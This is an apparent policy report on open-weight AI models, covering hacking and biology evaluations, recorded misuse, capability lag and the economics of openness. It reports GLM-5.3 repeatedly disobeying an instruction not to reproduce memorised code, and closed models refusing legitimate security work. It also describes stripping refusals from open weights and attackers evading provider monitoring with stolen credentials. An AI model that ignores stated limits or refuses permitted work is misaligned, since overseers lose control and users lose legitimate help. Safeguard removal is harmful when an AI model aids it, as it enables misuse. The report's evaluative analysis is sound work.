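Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code memorised from training, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes only to support what it had already found. Memorised code helps with a planted flaw because the model can compare the altered program with the original. It would help much less with a flaw that was in the original all along, which is the kind an attacker usually wants, so these tests can overstate a model's ability to find flaws. The finding doesn't affect the three completed attacks, which came from a different test. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code.

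In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced it anyway, and got correct answers that way. This might be a nuisance for a criminal who wants an obedient tool, but it is a more serious problem for a company that uses the model to check its own systems and needs it to stay within limits.

### Biological weapons

Researchers can't test directly whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory work. The results are less conclusive than those of the hacking tests.

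Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI published the most careful study any developer has done of its own open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could. Besides removing its refusals, they trained it on tasks relevant to creating a biological threat, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that require breaking into a test system and retrieving a hidden piece of text.

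Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a large advance over them. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing the model.

Unlike an ordinary safety test, the study measures what a model can do after an attacker has improved it. It also compares that model with closed and open alternatives, much as Kapoor and colleagues had asked. Its weakness is that OpenAI chose the training, the tests and the threshold for a model it wanted to release. The study also covers only the attacks OpenAI thought of, and better training methods or search tools could later raise the model's abilities. The results can't be extended to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which are much more capable.

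CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models did, and in greater detail. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how detailed the answer was, not whether it was right, and a confident wrong answer could waste a would-be attacker's time. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily GLM-5.2 answers than of how much danger it adds. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so someone who altered the weights could expect even fewer refusals.

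Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, to test whether answers from language models help beginners in a laboratory. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Hong and colleagues had registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

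The trial's main measure was how many people completed the core series of tasks. In the group with language models 5.2 per cent did (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) in the internet group, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole series. Models were already scoring well on written biology tests, and the trial is good evidence that such scores overstate how useful a model is to a beginner in the laboratory, where much of the work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

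So few people finished in either group, though, that the trial could have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from those counts suggests the models could have raised the completion rate by as much as about six percentage points, nearly doubling it. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, though that too could have been chance. Hong and colleagues' best estimate from pooling the tasks was that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from a modest reduction to more than double.

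The trial therefore gives some reassurance about novices using the models of mid-2025. It can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, or with a year to practise instead of a summer. It also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from a model that helps them plan and solve problems. The trial compared language models with the internet, not open-weight models with closed ones, so it didn't measure the marginal risk of open release.

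### Recorded attacks

Tests show what a model can do when given a task. Knowing whether open-weight models have increased harm also requires evidence of what attackers have done with them, and that evidence is much scarcer.

In August 2026 Axios reported that Dream, a cybersecurity company, had found that an attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An agent is a program that gives a model tools, breaks a job into steps and feeds the results back to the model. An open-source agent can call a closed model, so Dream's finding doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight one. Even if they did, the attack is weak evidence of marginal risk until someone establishes what the model contributed and whether the attackers could have managed with something else.

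In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, gives a reason to expect attackers to move to open-weight models. A hacker who uses a closed developer's hosted model has to keep opening false accounts and persuading the model to help. Even if that works, the provider's logs record the hacker's methods, goals and targets, and investigators can read them afterwards. Saxe thinks this deterred many attackers from using AI agents in earnest. He argues that GLM-5.2 removed the deterrent because a group can run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips and easily train it to agree to anything.

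He expects criminals to start selling one another access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords and malware. This was a prediction, made shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, and he did not document any attacks. He wants defenders to get much wider access to the best models, including Mythos, and thinks it was a mistake to withhold a closely monitored model from them when attackers could download a nearly comparable one. He does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights.

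Running a model privately also costs more than the lowest estimates. The $20.40 figure for an exploit in Anthropic's study is based on Zhipu's hosted rates, and using that service leaves records with Zhipu. Someone who wants no records has to find and pay for the hardware, and Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that criminals had not made more use of DeepSeek's already powerful V4 models, and suggested this was because large models are hard to run and renting them from another company risks exposure.

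Meanwhile, attackers have kept using closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies used Claude throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The spies stole design information about military drones, mail from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

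Other cases involved criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and, from another company, data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. Anthropic estimates that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but it had no comparable group of attackers working without AI.

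These cases weaken the claim that misuse is mainly a problem of open weights. The attackers got serious help from Anthropic's closed models even though the company was watching for them, and in several cases it stopped them only after they had done a lot of damage. Attackers could also avoid some of the exposure that Saxe describes. The criminals stole companies' credentials for AI services and used one set for about three weeks, so their activity appeared under a paying customer's name.

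Yet Anthropic cut these attackers off and passed what it had learned to the authorities. Zhipu could not do either with someone running GLM-5.3 on private servers. Anthropic also says it found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their stricter safeguards. The company has an interest in that conclusion and can count only the misuse it detects.

Comparing the number of recorded attacks using open-weight and closed models would be misleading. The developer of a closed model can search its logs and publish what it finds. Nobody has logs for private copies of an open-weight model, and the victim of a break-in may find the attacker's tools without learning which model wrote them. Attackers could therefore be using open-weight models widely while few cases become known. But the lack of records is not evidence of harm, and people who want to restrict release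 still have to show that the harm exists or is likely.

Tests show that open-weight models can build working exploits and sometimes complete an attack on a weakly defended network. The evidence on biology is more limited and doesn't yet show that an open-weight model would enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. The tests and recorded cases don't show how much harm open-weight models have caused in either field, or that any particular attack would have failed without one.

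## How soon do open-weight models catch up, and who gains from the delay?

Closed models usually reach a new level of capability before open-weight models do. Until open-weight models catch up, anyone who wants that capability has to go through a developer that can monitor use, refuse requests and ban users. A long lag gives companies and governments time to repair the weaknesses a new model exposes before attackers have a private copy of something similar. If the lag is short, the safeguards on closed models still delay misuse, but nobody has much time to prepare.

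### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test and subtracting its release date from the open-weight model's. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), defines the lag this way. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

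A model's measured lag depends on the test. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI also found different lags with two kinds of hacking test.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
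| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by months, because only a few closed models set a new record each year. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on it in April 2026, level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 came out the same month and scored 151.6, above GPT-5, so its lag is measured against Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. The two open-weight models were less than two points apart, while Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 alone is nearly 11 points wide.

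Release dates can also be misleading. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026 but made available only to selected defenders, so a lag counted from that date measures how long they had the model to themselves rather than how long ordinary customers had been able to use a similar one.

Equal scores don't always mean equal usefulness either. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on several benchmarks in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

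### AISI's study of hacking ability

A study AISI published in July 2026 gives the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two most likely candidates for the best open-weight hacking model when they were released, with a series of closed models.

The first part used 70 short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorted the tasks into four levels by the experience a technical person would typically need to solve them: 18 required little security experience, 25 required one to three years, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at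 all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used simulated networks, including the 32-step attack on a company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress, which put it level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had never been at the frontier in hacking.

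AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro, which had still not caught up with a weaker closed model on the networks after seven months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models on servers from companies other than their developers, so its actual costs may have differed.

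AISI puts less weight on the network results because they come from only a few networks, none of which had active defenders. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns against applying the result to other fields. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much the lag has shrunk.

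### Estimates since July

On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, up from the three months Epoch estimated in October 2025, while the hacking lag shrank in AISI's tests. Each figure is based on so few models that neither change is firm evidence of a trend.

Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The research firm Lyptus tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

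A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the highest of any open-weight model, while the leading American models scored 76 per cent. AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one exploit test in August.

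Two tests published in November found smaller differences. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved users, met about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek open-weight model met 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. DeepSeek fell further behind in the harder scenario, where the model had to go through one company's network to reach another's. It met 21 of 31 objectives, against 27 for OpenAI's model, but each attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

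The security company A Security planted flaws in web applications built for its test, so that no model could have seen them before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them per run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic model. A Security also gave every model the same list of leads to follow inside its own system, so the models had much less planning to do than in a real attack.

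Meanwhile, frontier models have improved again. On 1 December AISI published results from a simulated company network that it had hardened with help from security specialists, without planting a route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in every completed run. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that it had come top in AISI's older network test in July.

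AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The lag for this capability can't be measured until an open-weight model succeeds on the same network.

### What a lag means for the tasks a model can do

A lag in months can be converted into a rough difference in ability. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of the hacking tasks it completes with a given reliability, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

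Suppose that this doubling continues steadily and that open-weight models follow the same path some months later. Then:

open-weight horizon ÷ closed horizon = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of four months, the ratio is 2^(−4/4.7), or about 0.55. With a lag of seven months, it is 2^(−7/4.7), or about 0.36. If the best closed model could do tasks that take an expert 10 hours, the best open-weight model could do tasks that take an expert about 5.5 hours with a four-month lag, or about 3.6 hours with a seven-month lag.

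This calculation is only an illustration, because AISI estimated the lag from success rates, not time horizons, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than the 4.7-month trend. Lyptus found a longer doubling time of 5.7 months, which would raise the ratios to 0.61 and 0.43, since a given lag represents less ability when the frontier moves more slowly.

Results also depend on the token budget. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon at 50 per cent reliability rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker with a cheap open-weight model might therefore make up for some of the lag by letting it work longer. This doesn't always work, as V4-Pro did poorly on AISI's network even with 100 million tokens.

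Attackers may not need a frontier model. Someone who wants to break into a weakly defended company needs a model that can defeat that company's defences, and gains nothing from a more capable closed model. The important date for a particular target is therefore when an open-weight model can first defeat its defences.

### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the lag an "adaptation buffer" in 2025. She argued that dangerous capabilities become cheaper and spread after the first model reaches them, and that societies should use the time to strengthen their defences rather than rely on stopping the spread. AISI similarly argues that if defenders against hacking can use the best closed models first, they can find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model that finds the same ones.

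Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners in April 2026, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, so that they could look for flaws in their own software. IBM got access in May, and Anthropic expanded the project in June. Zhipu did something similar on a smaller scale in August, giving selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Axios.

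The November 2026 paper *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examined whether Glasswing helped by comparing the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which could not take part because Anthropic bars Chinese companies from its models. It measured how much the Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws changed after they got access, then subtracted the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. The difference is the effect of Glasswing only if both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

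A summary of the paper quoted by Mediafax puts the increase at about 120 per cent, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month on a base of 29. Flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about four a month to 32. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent. That comparison is probably fairer, because large Western firms are more like the Glasswing members and could also use other strong models. Anthropic chose the members, and may have picked firms that were already about to search harder.

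More disclosures don't necessarily mean fewer successful break-ins. After someone finds a flaw, a programmer has to write a fix, the company has to send it out and users have to install it. Until users install it, the fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in Firefox's source code but had not yet reached users, and a single click would have been enough for a user to fall victim.

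Defenders who use a strong model to find more flaws also have to get the fixes to users faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's December results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security. The centre also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### Who gains from wide access?

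Project Glasswing rests on the idea that a small group of defenders should have the best models first. Supporters of open release object that most defenders are outside the group. antirez, the creator of Redis, complains that open-source maintainers outside such programmes miss bugs they could find with access. He expects people with bad intentions to get around the restriction by gaining access to closed models or further training open-weight ones. Much commercial software includes code from small open-source projects, so a flaw that a volunteer lacked the tools to find can end up in a large company's product.

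Filters on closed models can also obstruct the defenders who do have access. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes closed models that openly refuse security work and others that seem to get worse at it without explanation. Filters also obstructed Hugging Face when it investigated its July break-in. The three writers' company, Hacktron, sells AI security testing and so has a commercial interest in having several model suppliers, but they found that open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones at rediscovering flaws in a web application.

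In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims more broadly that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A company can indeed copy a software fix to every user at almost no cost, while an attacker has to find another flaw. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

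Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different defenders. A browser maker with automatic updates can protect most of its users within days of finishing a fix, so a lag of four to seven months gives it time for several rounds of searching and repair. A hospital may depend on old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates, or that staff can't switch off for maintenance. Replacing that equipment could take years, leaving the hospital vulnerable long after the same lag had ended. Wide access would help the hospital find its weaknesses, but not fix them any faster.

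### Why biology may favour the attacker

The companies that signed the July letter supporting open weights argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as his example. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines.

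The history of those vaccines supports him on the speed of the defence. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies designed candidate vaccines within weeks. Regulators first authorised one in December, after trials that had to wait for volunteers to be exposed to the virus in everyday life. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and most people in the world waited until well into 2021 or later. A better AI model could shorten the design stage, which was already the quickest.

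Amodei's claim about the speed of the attack is much less certain. Making a weapon also takes laboratory work, materials and repeated testing, and the trial by Hong and colleagues did not show that language models enabled beginners to complete a comparable series of tasks. Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry about future models and wants tests before release to settle it. But if a model did enable beginners to make a weapon, wide access would help defenders far less than it does in software, because they would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

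Some supporters of open release accept much of this. Sanfilippo counts a virus made by a few individuals among the greatest dangers of AI, although he doesn't think today's open-weight models pose that danger. He favours filtering the training data for more capable models.

Other biological defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders, but most of these measures take years to put in place across a country. A lag of four to seven months would be long enough to start such a programme but not to finish it. It is also shorter than the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took to reach authorisation.

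## Why do some developers say openness matters less in AI than in software?

Much of the case for open weights draws on the history of open-source software. Programmers read, corrected and extended shared code, and the results, such as the Linux operating system, now run most of the internet's servers. If publishing weights has similar benefits, restricting the most capable models would mean losing a lot. Dario Amodei thinks the comparison fails. In July 2025 he told Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, that open source was "a red herring" in AI, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).

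Kantrowitz had asked whether customers would replace Anthropic's models with open ones once those were good enough. Amodei was therefore talking about business competition, not about misuse. He made four claims:

1. Outsiders can't read a model's weights the way they can read a program's source code.
2. Outside contributions don't add up to a better model the way they add up to a better program.
3. Open weights aren't free to use, because someone has to pay for the hardware and make the model run fast on it.
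4. What counts in competition is how good a model is, not whether it is open.

Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that AI, as companies now build it, cannot be developed as open source. He himself said, more mildly, that the benefits of openness don't work in quite the same way.

### What researchers can learn from weights

Amodei is right that nobody can read weights the way they read code, since a single behaviour may depend on millions of them. James Landay of Stanford University accepts that weights alone tell scientists too little, but concludes that developers should publish more. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) presents his case for fully open-source models.

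Researchers who have the weights can still run experiments on them. As a model works, each layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers it passes to the next layer. Someone running a private copy can record all of them, change some, and see how the answer changes. A researcher might find a pattern that appears whenever the model refuses a request, suppress it, and check whether the refusals stop. This kind of work, called interpretability, is the nearest thing AI has to reading source code, but attackers can also learn from it how to remove refusals.

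A lot of safety research depends on access to model weights. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of 21 models to test how easily people can remove their safeguards. Outsiders could not have run the same attacks on Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

Amodei argued that hosted services increasingly offer the same things as open models. Customers can already fine-tune some closed models, and he said Anthropic was looking at ways to let them examine activations. That would help many researchers, but the developer would still decide who got access and which experiments to allow, and could retire the model before anyone had repeated the results. These limits matter most to researchers checking the developer's own safety claims.

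Readable code also protects users less than the comparison suggests, because it helps only if somebody reads it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in public source code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

### Does outside work add up?

When a programmer finds a mistake in open-source software, they can write a patch, a small change to particular lines of code. The maintainers check it and add it to the shared version, and everyone who installs the next release gets the fix. A program can include patches from thousands of people because most patches change different lines.

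Fine-tuned models are much harder to combine. Suppose a hospital trains its copy of Kimi K3 on medical notes and a law firm trains its own copy on contracts. Both have changed many of the same weights. Engineers can average the two sets of weights, which sometimes preserves both skills and sometimes damages them. When Moonshot trains a new base model, it will normally start from random weights, so neither customer's work will carry over.

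Methods do carry over from one developer's models to another's, though. The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lists 24 layers that use a variant of multi-head latent attention, a technique DeepSeek published in 2024. Attention is the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens, and it normally stores many numbers for each one. DeepSeek's technique compresses those numbers, so long texts take less memory to process.

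Moonshot also built on Muon, an optimiser (the procedure for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of training text) that independent researchers had published. Moonshot added a technique to keep training stable and used the result to train Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). It published three pieces of its own training infrastructure with K3, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

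Sometimes one developer's weights directly improve another's. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, which it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers.

A company can publish a method without publishing weights, so open weights aren't the only way to share advances. Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper. But companies that keep their weights private now tend to keep their methods private too. When Kantrowitz asked in the same podcast interview why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't discuss that externally. Published weights also let others check whether a method works as well as its inventors claim.

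Most outside work on open models fine-tunes them, compresses them to fit smaller machines, or makes them run faster. Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, and nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. They found few studies of what this work is worth to the economy. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that people don't necessarily use a project just because it is available.

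Amodei's claim therefore holds for a single set of weights but not for the field. Nobody can patch K3 the way programmers patch Linux, but each new open model can use the methods and software people developed for earlier ones.

### The cost of running Kimi K3

Amodei's point about hardware is easiest to check with numbers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot released them in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits for each. A byte is eight bits, so:

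2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3's weights take up about 1.49 terabytes, so holding them takes 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100. At exactly four bits per weight, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes and fit on 18 chips. But according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, each group of 32 weights also shares an eight-bit scaling number, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can run to a million tokens.

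Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so hosting K3 would take three servers of H100s. Saxe estimated that a group could run GLM-5.2 on eight of Nvidia's newer H200s, but K3 wouldn't fit in their combined memory of about 1.1 terabytes. K3's page lists one compatible Dell server, which uses B300 chips, and eight of those have more than two terabytes of memory. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, that server would cost about $350,000 a year.

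K3's design reduces the computation needed to run it, but not the memory. Most of its layers divide their weights into 896 groups, called experts, and use only 16 of them for any one token. Processing a token therefore uses about 104 billion weights, less than 4 per cent of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

A lone user would leave most of that hardware idle. A company with hundreds of users can process their requests together, so each time a chip reads an expert from memory, it can use that expert for several people's tokens. This makes each answer much cheaper, which is why most people who use K3 will do so through somebody else's servers.

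Smaller models are different. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in the same four-bit format, and one of them runs on a good laptop.

| Model | Weights | Size at four bits each | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | About 11 gigabytes | A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 59 gigabytes | One 80-gigabyte chip |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 19 such chips, counting the scaling numbers |

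Tech Policy Press counts two million open models on Hugging Face and notes that many run on a laptop. Those that do don't require users to pay for cloud hosting, but they are far weaker than the frontier models Amodei had in mind.

### Competition between hosts

Openness affects the price of using a model, even though someone must still pay for the hardware. Only Anthropic and its partners can sell access to Claude, so Anthropic can charge much more than it costs to run. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, subject to the licence, so hosts selling the same model have to compete on price and speed. This competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

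Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed models using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models and hosts. Closed models cost about six times as much per token on average. Their advantage on benchmarks was only about 10 per cent, and open models usually caught up within three to six months. Closed models still handled 80 per cent of the tokens and earned more than 95 per cent of the revenue.

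Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model even though a cheaper open one scored better. If all these customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70 per cent. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings for 2025 would be $24.8 billion, with estimates ranging from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Customers could have made these savings but didn't. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers of open models would lose only $350 million to $1.23 billion by moving to closed ones. The savings estimate also depends on a large extrapolation, because OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market, and its customers may choose models differently from a bank with a long contract. The data exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines.

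The customers also may not have made a mistake. Price and benchmark scores don't capture reliability, trust in the supplier, the cost of switching, or reluctance to use Chinese models, and Nagle and Yue could not tell these reasons apart. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and signed the July letter. The paper does show that competition between hosts led to much lower prices, which Amodei didn't mention when he said that open models aren't free.

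Licences could weaken that competition. Large hosts of K3.1 Pro need a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot may be able to take a share of their income or limit the number of hosts.

### Do customers care whether a model is open?

Amodei said that when DeepSeek released a model, he asked only whether it was good and whether it was better than Anthropic's at the things that matter. The 2025 market partly supports him, since customers paid much more for closed models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that closed models did the high-value work while open models did large volumes of cheaper work. But Nagle and Yue found that customers often chose a closed model that scored worse than an open one, so measured quality doesn't fully explain their choices.

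Use of open models has grown since then. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found in June 2026 that they produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter that he could classify. But if closed models still cost six times as much, their 30.9 per cent of the tokens would bring in nearly three-quarters of the revenue.

Financial markets offer a weaker hint that openness matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. Investors might expect more companies to build on an open model, or they might see different risks in it, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

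Some customers want things that even a better closed model can't give them, such as privacy or offline use. They may also want a model that nobody can take away. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for any foreign national to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 worldwide, as *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts. A customer running K3 on its own servers can't lose the model that way.

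Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, concedes that open weights may never produce the kind of collaboration that built Linux. He thinks they can still change the market by giving buyers "a credible right to exit". If a customer can move its work to an open model, its supplier has less freedom to raise prices or change the terms, even if the customer never moves. Ramakrishnan therefore accepts what Amodei said about contributions but rejects Amodei's conclusion. He was writing for Armilla, which insures businesses against AI failures.

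The right to exit is less useful if the developer doesn't release its next model openly. The analyst firm RedMonk classed 51 per cent of the 96 models it was tracking in September 2026 as open in some way, but it found that developers often change how open their models are. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot gave K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Customers can keep the version they have downloaded, but it will gradually fall behind newer models.

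Open models aren't always cheaper for the customer either. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out that this depends on an organisation's skills and experience. A company that has to hire engineers to run a model could easily spend more on them than it saves on tokens.

### The industry letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made the case for open weights on 24 July 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face.

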